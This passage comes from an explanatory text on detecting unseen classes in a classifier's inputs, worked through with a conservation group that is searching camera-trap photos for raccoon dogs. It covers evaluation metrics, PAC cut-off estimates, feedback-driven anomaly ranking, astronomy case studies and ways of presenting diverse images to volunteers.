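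Testing with photographs of animals from other continents is quicker, because the group doesn't have to retrain anything. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this in *COOD* for a classifier of 972 kinds of Norwegian vertebrate. The near cases were vertebrates from outside Norway, the intermediate cases were Norwegian plants, insects and other non-vertebrates, and the far cases were photographs without any organism. But such pictures also come from other cameras and places, which may make them easier to spot.

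Hogeweg and colleagues also examined how to treat images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. The scores of these images overlap with those of new classes, so the best detection rates all came from evaluations that left them out. Leaving them out is reasonable when a system should reject both kinds of image, but the conservation group has to keep them in, because a badger mislabelled as a boar takes up one of the 100 places.

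### When the pretrained network has seen the species

Even if the group withholds badgers from its own data, the pretrained network it starts with may already have learned from images of them. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include badgers and red foxes but not raccoon dogs. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore separate the withheld badgers from the other species better than it will separate raccoon dogs. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the pretraining data for models such as CLIP are not public, so outsiders cannot assemble classes that are certain to be new to the model.

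Test data can also overlap with the images that a method trains on as examples of "unknown". Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier test that used ImageNet for these examples and then measured detection on birds and dogs, which ImageNet also contains.

How much this inflates results is less clear. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, helped more with new classes that ImageNet-21K already contained, and found no substantial difference. A detector can also miss new classes that were in its pretraining data. The paper's best detector accepted 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals as known, often confusing them with sea lions. A classifier trained on the ImageNet-21K labels recognised 92 percent of the same animals as fur seals, so the information was available but the novelty score did not use it.

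The group should start the test from the same pretrained network it will use in the forest and give less weight to results for species that are common on the internet.

### What AUROC leaves out

Precision is the fraction of selected images that show the new species, and recall is the fraction of all images of the new species that are selected. Precision at 100 is the precision of the 100 top-ranked images. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average of the precision at each rank where an image of the new species appears.

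The table compares three invented rankings of the 10,000 images, 200 of which show raccoon dogs.

| Order of the images | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 known images, all 200 raccoon dogs, the other known images | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 196 raccoon dogs, all known images, the last 4 raccoon dogs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |
| 40 raccoon dogs, 60 known images, everything else at random | 0.60 | 0.23 | 40% |

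In the top row, every raccoon dog ranks above 9,604 of the 9,800 known images, or 98 percent. In the middle row, 196 of the 200 raccoon dogs, also 98 percent, rank above every known image. Both rows therefore have the same AUROC, but someone who inspects the 100 highest-ranked images finds no raccoon dogs in the top row and 100 in the middle row.

AUPRC distinguishes these two rankings, but it can also mislead. The ranking with an AUPRC of 0.31 scores more than 15 times what a random order would get, yet its first 196 images are all of known species. The ranking in the bottom row has a lower AUROC and AUPRC, but it would give the group 40 images of raccoon dogs.

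Since the group has time for 100 images, it should choose a ranking by precision at 100. This measure ignores the order within the top 100 and below it, so it varies more from draw to draw than the other two, and the group needs to average it over several mock seasons. Even a perfect ranking would score only 20 percent, because the season has 20 raccoon dogs.

### What a low share does to precision

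Many papers report detection rates at a threshold instead. Suppose a method catches 90 percent of new images and wrongly flags 5 percent of known ones. In the forest, it flags 180 raccoon dogs and 490 images of known species, so its precision is 180 / 670, or 27 percent. On a test set with 200 new and 200 known images, the same method would flag 180 new images and 10 known ones, for a precision of 95 percent. In general,

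precision = α × recall / [α × recall + (1 − α) × false-alarm rate]

Precision would fall to 3.5 percent if the season had 20 raccoon dogs instead of 200. With the original 200, the method would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 to 1.8 percent to reach 50 percent precision. The mock season therefore needs a realistic share of the withheld species. If the group is unsure of the share, it can try several, such as 0.5, 2 and 5 percent.

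When a score flags only 1 percent of known images, these false alarms are the most unusual ones, and AUROC depends only slightly on them. Hogeweg and colleagues found that some scores with a high AUROC caught relatively few new images at this false-alarm rate.

### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that rarity is not a good reason to prefer AUPRC. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for unbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

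Their argument starts from two formulas. For each new-class image, let F be the fraction of known images ranked above it, and R the fraction of all images ranked above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − α) × average of (F / R)

The averages are taken over all the new-class images. Dividing by R gives more weight to errors near the top of the list, where R is small. Suppose one correction swaps the 20th raccoon dog, at place 51, with the known image at place 50, and another swaps the 190th, at place 5,001, with the known image at place 5,000. Each correction raises AUROC by one part in 1.96 million, but the first raises AUPRC about a thousand times as much as the second.

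McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how people will use the scores. They recommend AUROC for comparing methods when nobody knows the eventual use, and for screening, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list matters, for example when chemists select a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Inspecting 100 photographs is much more like selecting molecules than screening, so AUPRC suits the conservation group better than AUROC, even though the usual justification for preferring it is wrong. Precision at 100 is a better choice still, because AUPRC also depends on the ranking below the top 100, which nobody will inspect.

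They also prove that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In their simulations, 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other were positive. Using AUPRC to choose changes to the ranking improved it mostly for the 5 percent group, and in one version of the simulation made it worse for the 1 percent group. On four real datasets, the evidence for this effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed more. If raccoon dogs are common at the lowland cameras and rare in the hills, a ranking chosen by AUPRC may work mainly in the lowlands. Precision at 100 has the same problem, since lowland images alone could fill the list. The group should check its results separately for each area.

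### Known classes in standard test sets

All these measures depend on the "new" images belonging to no known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the main collections used to test detectors for ImageNet classifiers. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5 percent of the images showed something from one of the 1,000 known classes. The figure was 57.0 percent for Species, 25.6 percent for Textures and 2.5 percent for a set of plants.

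Some of the overlap comes from the choice of classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, as when a picture of stripes shows a zebra. Such images lower the scores of good classifiers. One photograph of a flying fox, labelled as belonging to no known class, has oranges in the background, which are a known class. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the evaluation counted this as a failure. The weaker ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so its answer counted as a successful detection.

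Bitterwolf and colleagues set each method's threshold to accept 95 percent of known images, then measured the share of supposedly new images it accepted. Removing the images that contained known objects lowered this share on Species by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the share fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Both methods were better than the original images had suggested, and the gap between them was larger.

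The three researchers built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked every image themselves. Detection varied greatly between classes. The detector that missed nearly all the fur seals also accepted 84 percent of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. They therefore recommend reporting the result for every class along with the average, and the conservation group should do the same for each species it withholds.

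### Skin conditions withheld from a classifier

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports a withheld-class test on 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs and a diagnosis that combined the opinions of several dermatologists. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases were the known classes. The researchers divided the other 199 conditions into 68 that some methods could use in training as examples of "other", 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The final test had 1,192 cases of known conditions and 937 of unseen ones.

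| Method | Trained on other rare conditions? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.721 |
| One "other" class | Yes | 0.756 |
| A separate class for each rare condition, plus a penalty for confusing known with rare | Yes | 0.794 |
| Five models of the previous kind, combined | Yes | 0.830 |

An "other" class helped here, and it helped more when its training examples were more varied, though it cannot cover everything. The AUROC of the method with separate classes was 0.731 with 17 rare conditions in training and was still rising at 68 conditions.

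Even 0.830 is well below many published results on everyday photographs, and the test was easier than clinical use in some ways. The known and unseen cases came from the same sites, and the researchers had removed cases with more than one condition. Unseen conditions made up 44 percent of the test cases, while all rare conditions together made up about 22 percent of the whole collection. The reported area under the precision-recall curve, 0.858 for the combined models, is for finding known conditions, and a random order would already score 0.56. It therefore does not show how many unseen conditions a doctor would find at the top of a list.

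The three-way split is worth copying. If the group tries six methods on the same species and keeps the best, that method's score will be partly luck. The group can instead choose the method on ten species and measure its performance on the other ten.

Anudeep and Sundaresan think testing only on withheld classes is too narrow for medicine. For images of skin, retinas and tissue, they also count unrelated photographs and, like BROAD, corrupted images as inputs to detect. For skin lesions, they report that their method lowers the false-positive rate by 13 percent on average, but this average does not show how much better the method finds unseen diseases.

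### Unseen insect species

The closest large test to the group's problem is *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for moth classifiers in which the unseen species range from moths in the same genus as a known species to insects that are not moths. *TerraIncognita* (2025) notes that Open-Insect also includes species that science has probably not described yet. This partly avoids the pretraining problem, because no caption on the internet could have named such a species. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods and found that simple scores computed from an already trained classifier remained a strong baseline.

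*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's Central American part to test a method that trains on additional species and learns a separate boundary around each known species. On unseen species from the same region, the AUROC was 0.958 for CUBE and 0.880 for Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis distance. On insects other than moths, the AUROCs were 0.991 and 0.974, so a test on only those insects would have hidden most of the difference between the methods.

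They also tested the methods on images from another source, Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| ASCOOD | 0.811 | 0.111 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.909 | 0.059 |
| FDBD | 0.944 | 0.190 |
| MixOE | 0.950 | 0.321 |
| CUBE | 0.961 | 0.388 |

Mahalanobis++ has a much higher AUROC than ASCOOD but only about half its AUPRC. FDBD, a score computed from an ordinary trained classifier, has an AUROC within two points of CUBE's, which fits the finding that simple scores are a strong baseline. Its AUPRC is only half of CUBE's. MixOE (Zhang et al., 2021), which trains on blends of known images and images of other things, scores less than one point higher than FDBD on AUROC but 13 points higher on AUPRC.

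A second version of CUBE also uses each photograph's location, and rates a photograph as more likely to show an unknown species when the predicted species does not normally live there. On unseen moths from other regions, location raised the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997. On the Panamanian images, it lowered the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.957 and the AUPRC from 0.388 to 0.360. Location is strong evidence when the test species come from somewhere else. The raccoon dogs appear on the same cameras as the badgers, so the group should take its withheld species from those cameras too.

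## Choosing how many inputs to inspect and learning from the answers

The conservation group has chosen a ranking by testing it on withheld species, and now has to decide how many of the top-ranked images to inspect. It has time for 100, but could recruit more volunteers if the next few hundred were likely to show many more raccoon dogs. The group can estimate how many more there would be before anyone opens a photograph.

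### Estimating what lies above a cut-off

A cut-off is a novelty score above which people inspect every image. With labelled images of the known species, the group can easily choose one that flags, say, 5 percent of them. Choosing one that catches a stated share of the new class is harder, because nobody has labelled examples of that class. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, solve this by subtraction. Without background shift, the mixture equation applies to scores as well as to images, so

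share of the new class above the cut-off = [share of deployed inputs above it − (1 − α) × share of training inputs above it] / α

Suppose 6.7 percent of the deployed images and 5 percent of the training images score above some cut-off. With α = 0.02, the result is (0.067 − 0.98 × 0.05) / 0.02 = 0.9. Of the 670 deployed images above the cut-off, the known species should account for 490, so the other 180 must be among the season's 200 raccoon dog images.

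The algorithm repeats this calculation at every score in the data. It then picks the highest cut-off at which the estimated share of missed inputs is no more than the group allows. As with the domain classifier, the model that scores the training images must not have trained on them.

The subtraction also shows what each further batch of images is worth. The table uses invented scores that fit the running example.

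| Images inspected | Deployed images above the cut-off | Training images above the cut-off | Estimated raccoon dogs | Raccoon dogs per 100 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.61% | 40 | 40 |
| 300 | 3.0% | 1.99% | 105 | 33 |
| 670 | 6.7% | 5.00% | 180 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 20.0% | 18.41% | 196 | 1 |

With these numbers, the group might recruit help to inspect 670 images, but inspecting 2,000 would mean looking at 1,330 more images to find 16 more raccoon dogs.

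The estimated counts depend little on α. If the group used α = 0.04, it would expect 190 raccoon dogs in the first 670 images instead of 180. The estimated share caught depends heavily on α, because those 190 would be 48 percent of a total of 400. A rough α is therefore enough to judge whether more looking is worthwhile, but not to support a claim that the group has found 90 percent of the raccoon dogs.

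### What the guarantee requires

Dividing by a small α magnifies chance errors. With 10,000 images in each set, the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.16, even if the group knows α exactly. Liu and colleagues prove how many inputs are enough. Let q be the share of the new class that the group is willing to miss, and let each set contain n inputs. If

n > ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α) / α]²

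then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen cut-off misses no more than q + ε of the new class. For α = 0.02 and ε = δ = 0.05, each set needs about 8.6 million images. For α = 0.2, about 71,000 would do. With 10,000 images and α = 0.02, the smallest ε the theorem allows is 1.46, which is no guarantee at all, since the cut-off can't miss more than the whole class.

The method did better in tests than the theorem would suggest. On data sets of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 inputs, where the new class made up at least 10 percent, cut-offs meant to catch 95 percent of the new class came very close to that target. On simulated data, where the new class made up as little as 1 percent, they often fell short, especially when both the new class's share and the sample were small.

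The guarantee covers only missed inputs. The false alarm rate depends on how well the novelty score separates the classes, and on six standard data sets the cut-offs flagged between 0.06 and 85 percent of the known inputs. If the score is weak, a group that wants to catch 95 percent of the raccoon dogs may have to inspect most of the season's inputs.

The guarantee also assumes no background shift. Suppose condensation pushes 6.8 percent of images of known species above the cut-off instead of 5 percent. Then 6.7 percent of all deployed images would lie above it, none of them showing raccoon dogs, and the formula would still return 0.9. The new inputs must also come from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing the inputs to avoid detection. This is a real concern in computer security but hardly one for wildlife images.

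Finally, the group must know α or an upper limit on it. Too high a value makes the cut-off lower than necessary, so it catches more of the new class but also flags more known inputs. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, the share of the new class caught rose by up to 4.7 points and the share of known inputs flagged rose by up to 24.6 points. Too low a value is worse for a group that wants to catch as much of the new class as possible. With α = 0.01 in the example above, the method would stop before image 300 with an estimated 90 percent of the raccoon dogs above the cut-off, when the true share would be less than half.

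Since unlabelled inputs alone don't determine α, the upper limit has to come from an expert or from people inspecting a sample.

### When a cut-off goes stale

The group may want to keep this season's cut-off for next year. If raccoon dogs become more or less common but look the same, the cut-off will still flag the same share of them. But the share of flagged images that show raccoon dogs will change, because precision depends on α. If a second new species arrives, the group can't infer its detection rate from the old one.

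In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much precision falls when the share of out-of-scope requests changes. They used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which fit none of the intents that the classifier knows. The system answers a request only when its confidence is above a cut-off. The default target was a precision of at least 90 percent, meaning that at least 90 percent of the answered requests should be right. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25 percent of the pool used to set the cut-off. When Priye and colleagues raised this share to 30 percent and kept the old cut-off, precision fell to 75.3 percent.

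They then tried to repair the cut-off by reweighting the old data to match the new share. With the correct share, precision recovered to 93.5 percent, but the system answered only 45.5 percent of requests. When a domain classifier estimated the weights, the system answered 68.7 percent of requests, but precision was 86.7 percent, below the target.

The conservation group can repeat the subtraction every season, but it needs a new value of α each time. It doesn't have to label any more images unless the forest or the cameras have changed, in which case it needs new labelled images of the known species.

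### Re-ranking after each answer

A cut-off leaves the ranking fixed, but what a person learns from the first images could improve the order of the rest. For example, if the first ten images all show hairless foxes, the next thirty may show them too. In active anomaly discovery, a person inspects the top image and says whether it is of interest, and the computer uses the answer to re-rank the remaining images before showing the next one.

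*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) uses a novelty score that is a weighted sum of many simple scores, each measuring how unusual an input's position is along one random direction in the data. All the weights start equal. After each answer, an optimisation procedure adjusts them so that inputs of interest score within the top 3 percent and rejected ones score below it, while a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. With 60 questions on small data sets and 100 on large ones, this method always found more anomalies than working down the original list. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) applied the same idea to isolation forests.

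An isolation forest consists of trees that split the data at random, again and again, until every input is alone. An unusual input tends to be alone after few splits, so a short path from the root of the tree means high novelty. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, give each step of each path a cost, which starts at 1. An input's total cost is the sum over its paths in all the trees, and the input with the lowest total comes first. After each answer, the rule in its simplest form updates every step e on the paths of the inspected input:

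θ_e ← θ_e − ηy, cost of step e = max(0, θ_e)

Here y is +1 if the input is of interest and −1 if it is not, θ_e starts at 1, and η sets the size of the change. Siddiqui and colleagues found that η = 1 worked well throughout. Rejecting an input increases θ_e for its steps, which moves similar inputs down the list, while marking an input as of interest decreases θ_e for its steps.

For example, a forest might have two trees and five images, which show two hairless foxes, two raccoon dogs and a badger. In each tree, the two foxes share the first step of their paths; the two raccoon dogs share the first two steps, and the badger shares only the first step with them.

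| Image | Cost at the start | After "not new" for fox 1 | After "new" for raccoon dog 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless fox 1 | 4 | inspected | inspected |
| Hairless fox 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Raccoon dog 1 | 6 | 6 | inspected |
| Raccoon dog 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Badger | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Fox 1 has the lowest total weight, so the group sees it first and rejects it. Each step on its paths now has a weight of 2 instead of 1. Fox 2 uses two of those steps, so its total rises from 5 to 7 and raccoon dog 1 moves to the top. When the group marks raccoon dog 1 as new, the weight of each step on its paths drops to 0. Raccoon dog 2 uses four of those steps, so its total drops from 8 to 4 and it comes next. In the original order, the group would have seen both foxes before any raccoon dog.

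The group could run an isolation forest on features from its pretrained network. The rule also works for a weighted sum of other scores, so the group could use the answers to shift weight between scores such as the energy score and the domain classifier's output.

### How much the answers help

Siddiqui and colleagues compared their feedback method with a fixed isolation-forest list over 100 rounds. On six standard data sets, their method nearly always found more anomalies, in some cases at more than twice the rate. They also ran hundreds of harder tests from an earlier evaluation of anomaly detectors. These tests came from six collections of data, and anomalies made up 1 percent of the inputs. Feedback helped on average in five of the six collections. On the sixth, which contains measurements of shellfish, one of the method's two versions found slightly fewer anomalies than the fixed list.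 The average number of anomalies found in 100 rounds stayed below 20 on all six collections, so even if feedback doubles the number found, most of the inspected inputs may still be uninteresting.

Learning only from "not new" answers usually beat the fixed list and could be more useful in the early rounds. Learning only from "new" answers sometimes started slowly and then overtook it. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that the anomalies form clusters, so that finding one leads to others like it. Raccoon dogs should follow this pattern if one of them ranks near the top to begin with.

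When there are several new classes, feedback can keep some of them from being found. Once the group has confirmed a few raccoon dogs, the list fills up with more of them, and a single image of an escaped raccoon may never come up. Siddiqui and colleagues aim to find as many anomalies as possible, which they distinguish from finding at least one example of every unknown class. If the group wants a list of all new species, it should stop giving positive feedback on raccoon dogs after the first few. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial remedy by choosing a batch of varied inputs for each round instead of a single one. This also suits volunteers who would rather look at ten photographs at a time.

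In all the tests so far, a computer supplied the correct answers from existing labels. A tired volunteer might wrongly reject a blurred raccoon dog, which would push similar images down the list. These tests don't measure how much harm such mistakes do.

### Searches in astronomy

Astronomers have used these methods on real surveys with far more objects than anyone could inspect. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) applied active anomaly discovery to light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time.

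Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, built a tool that asks for a relevance score r from 0 to 5 instead of a yes or no. A second model predicts r for the objects nobody has looked at, and the tool then adjusts each object's original novelty score S:

new score = S × tanh[exp(d/d₀) − 1 + arctanh(u)], with u = 0.1 + 0.85 × r/5

Here d is the distance in feature space from the object to its nearest inspected neighbour, and d₀ is the average of these distances. For an object with r = 0, the formula multiplies S by 0.10 if d = 0, by 0.63 if d is half the average, and by 0.95 if d equals the average. Rejecting one hairless fox would push down very similar images and leave the rest of the list almost unchanged. This reduces the risk of pushing a species that nobody has seen yet far down the list.

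Lochner and Bassett tested the tool on 61,578 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. They counted a galaxy as an anomaly if more than 90 percent of its volunteers had called it odd, which gave 924 anomalies, or 1.5 percent, close to the raccoon dogs' share. After learning from the volunteers' scores for the 200 highest-ranked galaxies, the tool roughly doubled the number of anomalies in the first 100. But a group with time to inspect only 100 images could not have supplied those 200 scores. In a simpler test on artificial curves, the ranking began to improve after about 30 answers.

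*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) compares Astronomaly with two newer tools. Protege, Astronomaly's successor, predicts how interesting each object is and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose the next object to ask about. PineForest uses an isolation forest, discarding trees that fail to separate the interesting objects from the rejected ones and growing random replacements. The tools searched for variable stars among 430,431 light curves, and for merging or disturbed galaxies in images from the Euclid space telescope. Each tool got 100 answers on each kind of data.

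| Tool | Variable stars in the first 100 | Of these, not in the catalogue | Merging or disturbed galaxies in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 3 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 16 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 9 | 29 |

Protege did best on the light curves and worst on the images. It found the most variable stars, 83, but only 3 of them were missing from the catalogue, compared with 16 for PineForest, so it was not the best at finding unknown objects. Most of the other objects Astronomaly showed were artefacts (faults in the data), as were 97 of the next 100 objects on its list.

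These counts don't show how much the answers helped, because the comparison had no fixed list. Sreejith and Nichol measured the effect in another experiment, in which they gave each tool 15 examples of RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, and then 100 answers. They tracked 50 other RR Lyrae stars. The share of these 50 in the top 100 rose from 4 to 96 percent with Protege, from 58 to 98 percent with PineForest, and from 4 to 6 percent with Astronomaly. The conservation group could do something similar once it suspects raccoon dogs, by supplying photographs of them from another country.

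Finally, Sreejith and Nichol combined Protege and PineForest to search 10,000 Euclid images, the same number as in the group's season. They found 799 galaxies with unusual shapes, including 202 ring galaxies, and 29 confirmed or possible strong lenses, in which a galaxy's gravity distorts the image of another behind it. Nine of these lens candidates were missing from the published catalogues they checked.

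The best tool depended on the data, so the group should choose one the way it chose its ranking, by testing the options on a mock season with one species withheld. The existing labels can stand in for the volunteers' answers.

### Confident errors that never reach the top

Feedback can only spread from images that people have seen, and raccoon dogs in the middle of the badger cluster may never reach the top of the ranking. If other raccoon dogs do reach it and share features with the hidden ones, people's answers about them can raise the hidden ones' ranks. Lochner and Bassett saw this with one class of artificial curves, which resembled the normal ones and ranked low at first. The class rose quickly after they marked a few examples as interesting.

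More answers won't help if the features don't record what makes an input unusual. The features Lochner and Bassett used for Galaxy Zoo describe a galaxy's shape but not its colour, so, as they point out, a search with these features would not detect "green peas", a rare type of galaxy known for its colour. Das and colleagues note more generally that some anomalies are not outliers, and that only the choice of features can fix this. The group can divide its 100 images between its first ranking and a second one based on a different pretrained network, which gives it another chance to notice animals that the first one misses.

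The group can also use the number of images given each label to choose which ones to inspect. Suppose the season has 980 real badgers, all labelled correctly, and the classifier also labels 150 raccoon dogs as badgers. It then reports 1,130 badgers, 15 percent more than there are. If last season's figures lead the group to expect about 980, it can inspect 20 random images from those labelled badger, regardless of the classifier's confidence. On average, 2.7 of them will show raccoon dogs, and the chance of seeing none is about 6 percent. If the 20 images were drawn at random from the whole season, that chance would be 67 percent. However, the higher count may reflect a real increase in badgers, in which case the group has used 20 of its 100 places on badgers.

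Checking at random for confident errors is slow when they are rare. Priye and colleagues simulated such errors in the CLINC data by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into wrong ones without changing the requests. Comparing deployed requests with training requests can't reveal these errors, because the requests are unchanged. They also tested a monitor that checked 5 percent of the traffic against the true answers. When 2.5 percent of the confident correct answers were made wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time.

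### What a random sample adds

A random sample finds few raccoon dogs, but it is the only part of the inspection that can put an upper limit on how many there are without relying on the novelty score. If new species made up 1 percent of the season's images, the chance of seeing none in 300 random images would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So if the group inspects 300 and finds none, it can say with 95 percent confidence that new species make up less than about 1 percent of the images. With no finds in 100 images the limit is 3 percent, and with none in 20 it is 14 percent.

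If 6 of the 300 images show raccoon dogs, the best estimate of α is 2 percent, and the 95 percent upper limit is about 3.9 percent. The group can use that limit as the α in Liu and colleagues' method, which then needs no assumption about how the new class differs from the known ones. Using the limit instead of the true value of 2 percent lowers the cut-off and gives the group more images to inspect.

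The top of a ranked list gives only a lower bound on α. If the first 100 of the 10,000 images contain 40 raccoon dogs, α is at least 0.4 percent, but it could be 2 or 10 percent, depending on how many more are further down the list. Re-ranking makes the inspected images even less representative, because each answer changes which images people see next.

The group can combine the two kinds of inspection by drawing 300 random images from the other 9,900 after finding 40 raccoon dogs in the top 100. If none of the 300 shows a new species, fewer than about 98 of the 9,900 do, and α lies between 0.4 and 1.4 percent. But in the running example, 160 raccoon dogs remain among the 9,900, so the sample would probably include four or five.

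If the group has time to inspect only 100 images and chooses 20 of them at random, it would find about seven fewer raccoon dogs from the ranked list, and the random sample would have a one-in-three chance of including any. This is not worthwhile if the aim is to identify the new species. It makes more sense if the group finds nothing in the top 80, since more images from the same list may fail for the same reason. If the group needs a figure for α, it should plan a separate session of at least 300 random images.

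These limits apply only to this season's images and assume that people recognise every raccoon dog they see. If volunteers mistake one raccoon dog in five for a badger, finding none in 300 images shows only that their share is below about 1.2 percent.

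## Presenting the examples so that people read them correctly

How often volunteers mistake a raccoon dog for a badger depends partly on what the group shows them. If 90 of the top 100 images show the same stream blurred by a fogged lens, volunteers learn all they can from the first two or three. The other blurred images displace images from further down the list, and tired volunteers may skim past the ten that differ.

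### Removing near-copies

The group can remove most near-copies in two passes. To deal with bursts, it first treats images that the same camera took within, say, five minutes of each other as one event and keeps only the highest-ranked. This rule misses near-copies taken further apart, such as those from a lens that stays fogged all week. The group then compares the features of the remaining images and, where two are nearly identical, keeps one.

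If the threshold for treating images as near-duplicates is too loose, removing duplicates can delete the new species. For example, a badger and a raccoon dog photographed at the same stream may have similar features because they share a background. Cropping the images reduces this risk, and the group can test the threshold on labelled pairs of different species from the same camera. It should also print the number of images each remaining image represents, because an odd shape that appears in 60 separate events is probably not an accident of the light, as it might be in a single picture.

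### Choosing varied images

Even without near-copies, a list can contain 30 hairless foxes in 30 different places. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) use an algorithm called DEMUD that picks each image for its difference from the images it has already picked. They apply it to whole collections. The conservation group could apply it to the 500 highest-ranked images:

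1. Compute a feature vector x for each of the 500 images.
2. Show the highest-ranked image and add it to the set of seen images.
3. Compute the mean μ of the seen images and a matrix U, whose columns are the k directions in which the seen images vary most.
4. For each image not yet shown, compute the closest match that these directions allow, x̂ = UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ, and the error R = ‖x − x̂‖.
5. Show the image with the largest error, add it to the seen images and go back to step 3.

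With only one seen image, there are no directions yet, so the error is the distance to that image. With two seen images, the error is the distance to the line through them. Suppose there are three features, and volunteers have seen a foggy deer at (2, 1, 0) and a hairless fox at (8, 1, 0).

| Image | Features | Error now | Error after raccoon dog 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy deer 2 | (2.5, 1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
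| Hairless fox 2 | (7.5, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Raccoon dog 1 | (5, 4, 4) | 5.0 | shown |
| Raccoon dog 2 | (6, 3.4, 3.8) | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Raccoon dog 1 comes next. Once volunteers have seen it, the error of raccoon dog 2 falls from 4.5 to 0.4, so another fox comes before raccoon dog 2. Re-ranking from "new" answers does the opposite and moves similar images up. DEMUD suits a first look at the kinds of image in the list, after which re-ranking is useful for collecting more examples.

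The algorithm can miss an unfamiliar animal, because any image on the line between the deer and the fox has an error of zero, even if it shows an animal that resembles neither. Using fewer directions than the data allow makes such misses less likely.

Lee and Wagstaff tested DEMUD on 6,712 images from the Curiosity rover on Mars, in 25 classes of 21 to 2,684 images each. Using features from an ordinary photograph classifier, DEMUD found an example of every class within 300 selections. It scored 94 for speed, compared with 76 for random selection, where 100 means that every selection finds a new class until none remain. On 1,000 everyday photographs in 20 equal classes, DEMUD's first 13 selections each came from a different class.

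They also report that a fixed ranking by the same kind of error did worse than random selection. This is weak evidence about fixed rankings in general, because they built the fixed model from the whole collection with as many directions as possible. Such a model reproduces every image almost exactly, so the ranking is based mostly on rounding errors.

### Grouping similar images

The group can place similar images side by side instead of leaving them out. A common method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of centres in feature space, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Volunteers then see one row per cluster, with a few images from near the centre and a few from the edge, where grouping mistakes tend to be.

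Someone has to choose the number of groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which groups a classifier's errors, argues for many small, uniform groups over a few large ones, because a large group can hide several distinct faults. Two rows of raccoon dogs, one by day and one by night, take the volunteers little extra time to check, but a single row that mixes raccoon dogs with dark badgers could lead them to dismiss both.

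The layout can also affect what people notice. *OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) arranges images in a grid so that unusual ones appear among similar images, with colours showing the predicted class and the novelty score. *Cluster-Aware Grid Layout* (2023) describes a later version that keeps each cluster together. One of OoDAnalyzer's authors tried the new version on the animal photographs from the earlier case study and found unusual images that he or she had missed when the old grid scattered them. This is weak evidence because it comes from one expert returning to familiar data, and a second look may help regardless of the layout.

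### Sorting images into known and new classes

After clustering the top of a ranking, people still have to decide which groups are new. Generalized category discovery is meant to make that decision automatically for all the unlabelled images. It assigns each image to either a known class or a new, unnamed one, and it can separate raccoon dogs from escaped raccoons, which a single novelty score cannot do.

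In *ProtoGCD*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give every class, known or new, a prototype, which is a typical direction μ_k in feature space. With all vectors scaled to length one, the probability that an image with features z belongs to class k is

p(k | z) = exp(μ_k·z / τ) / Σ_c exp(μ_c·z / τ)

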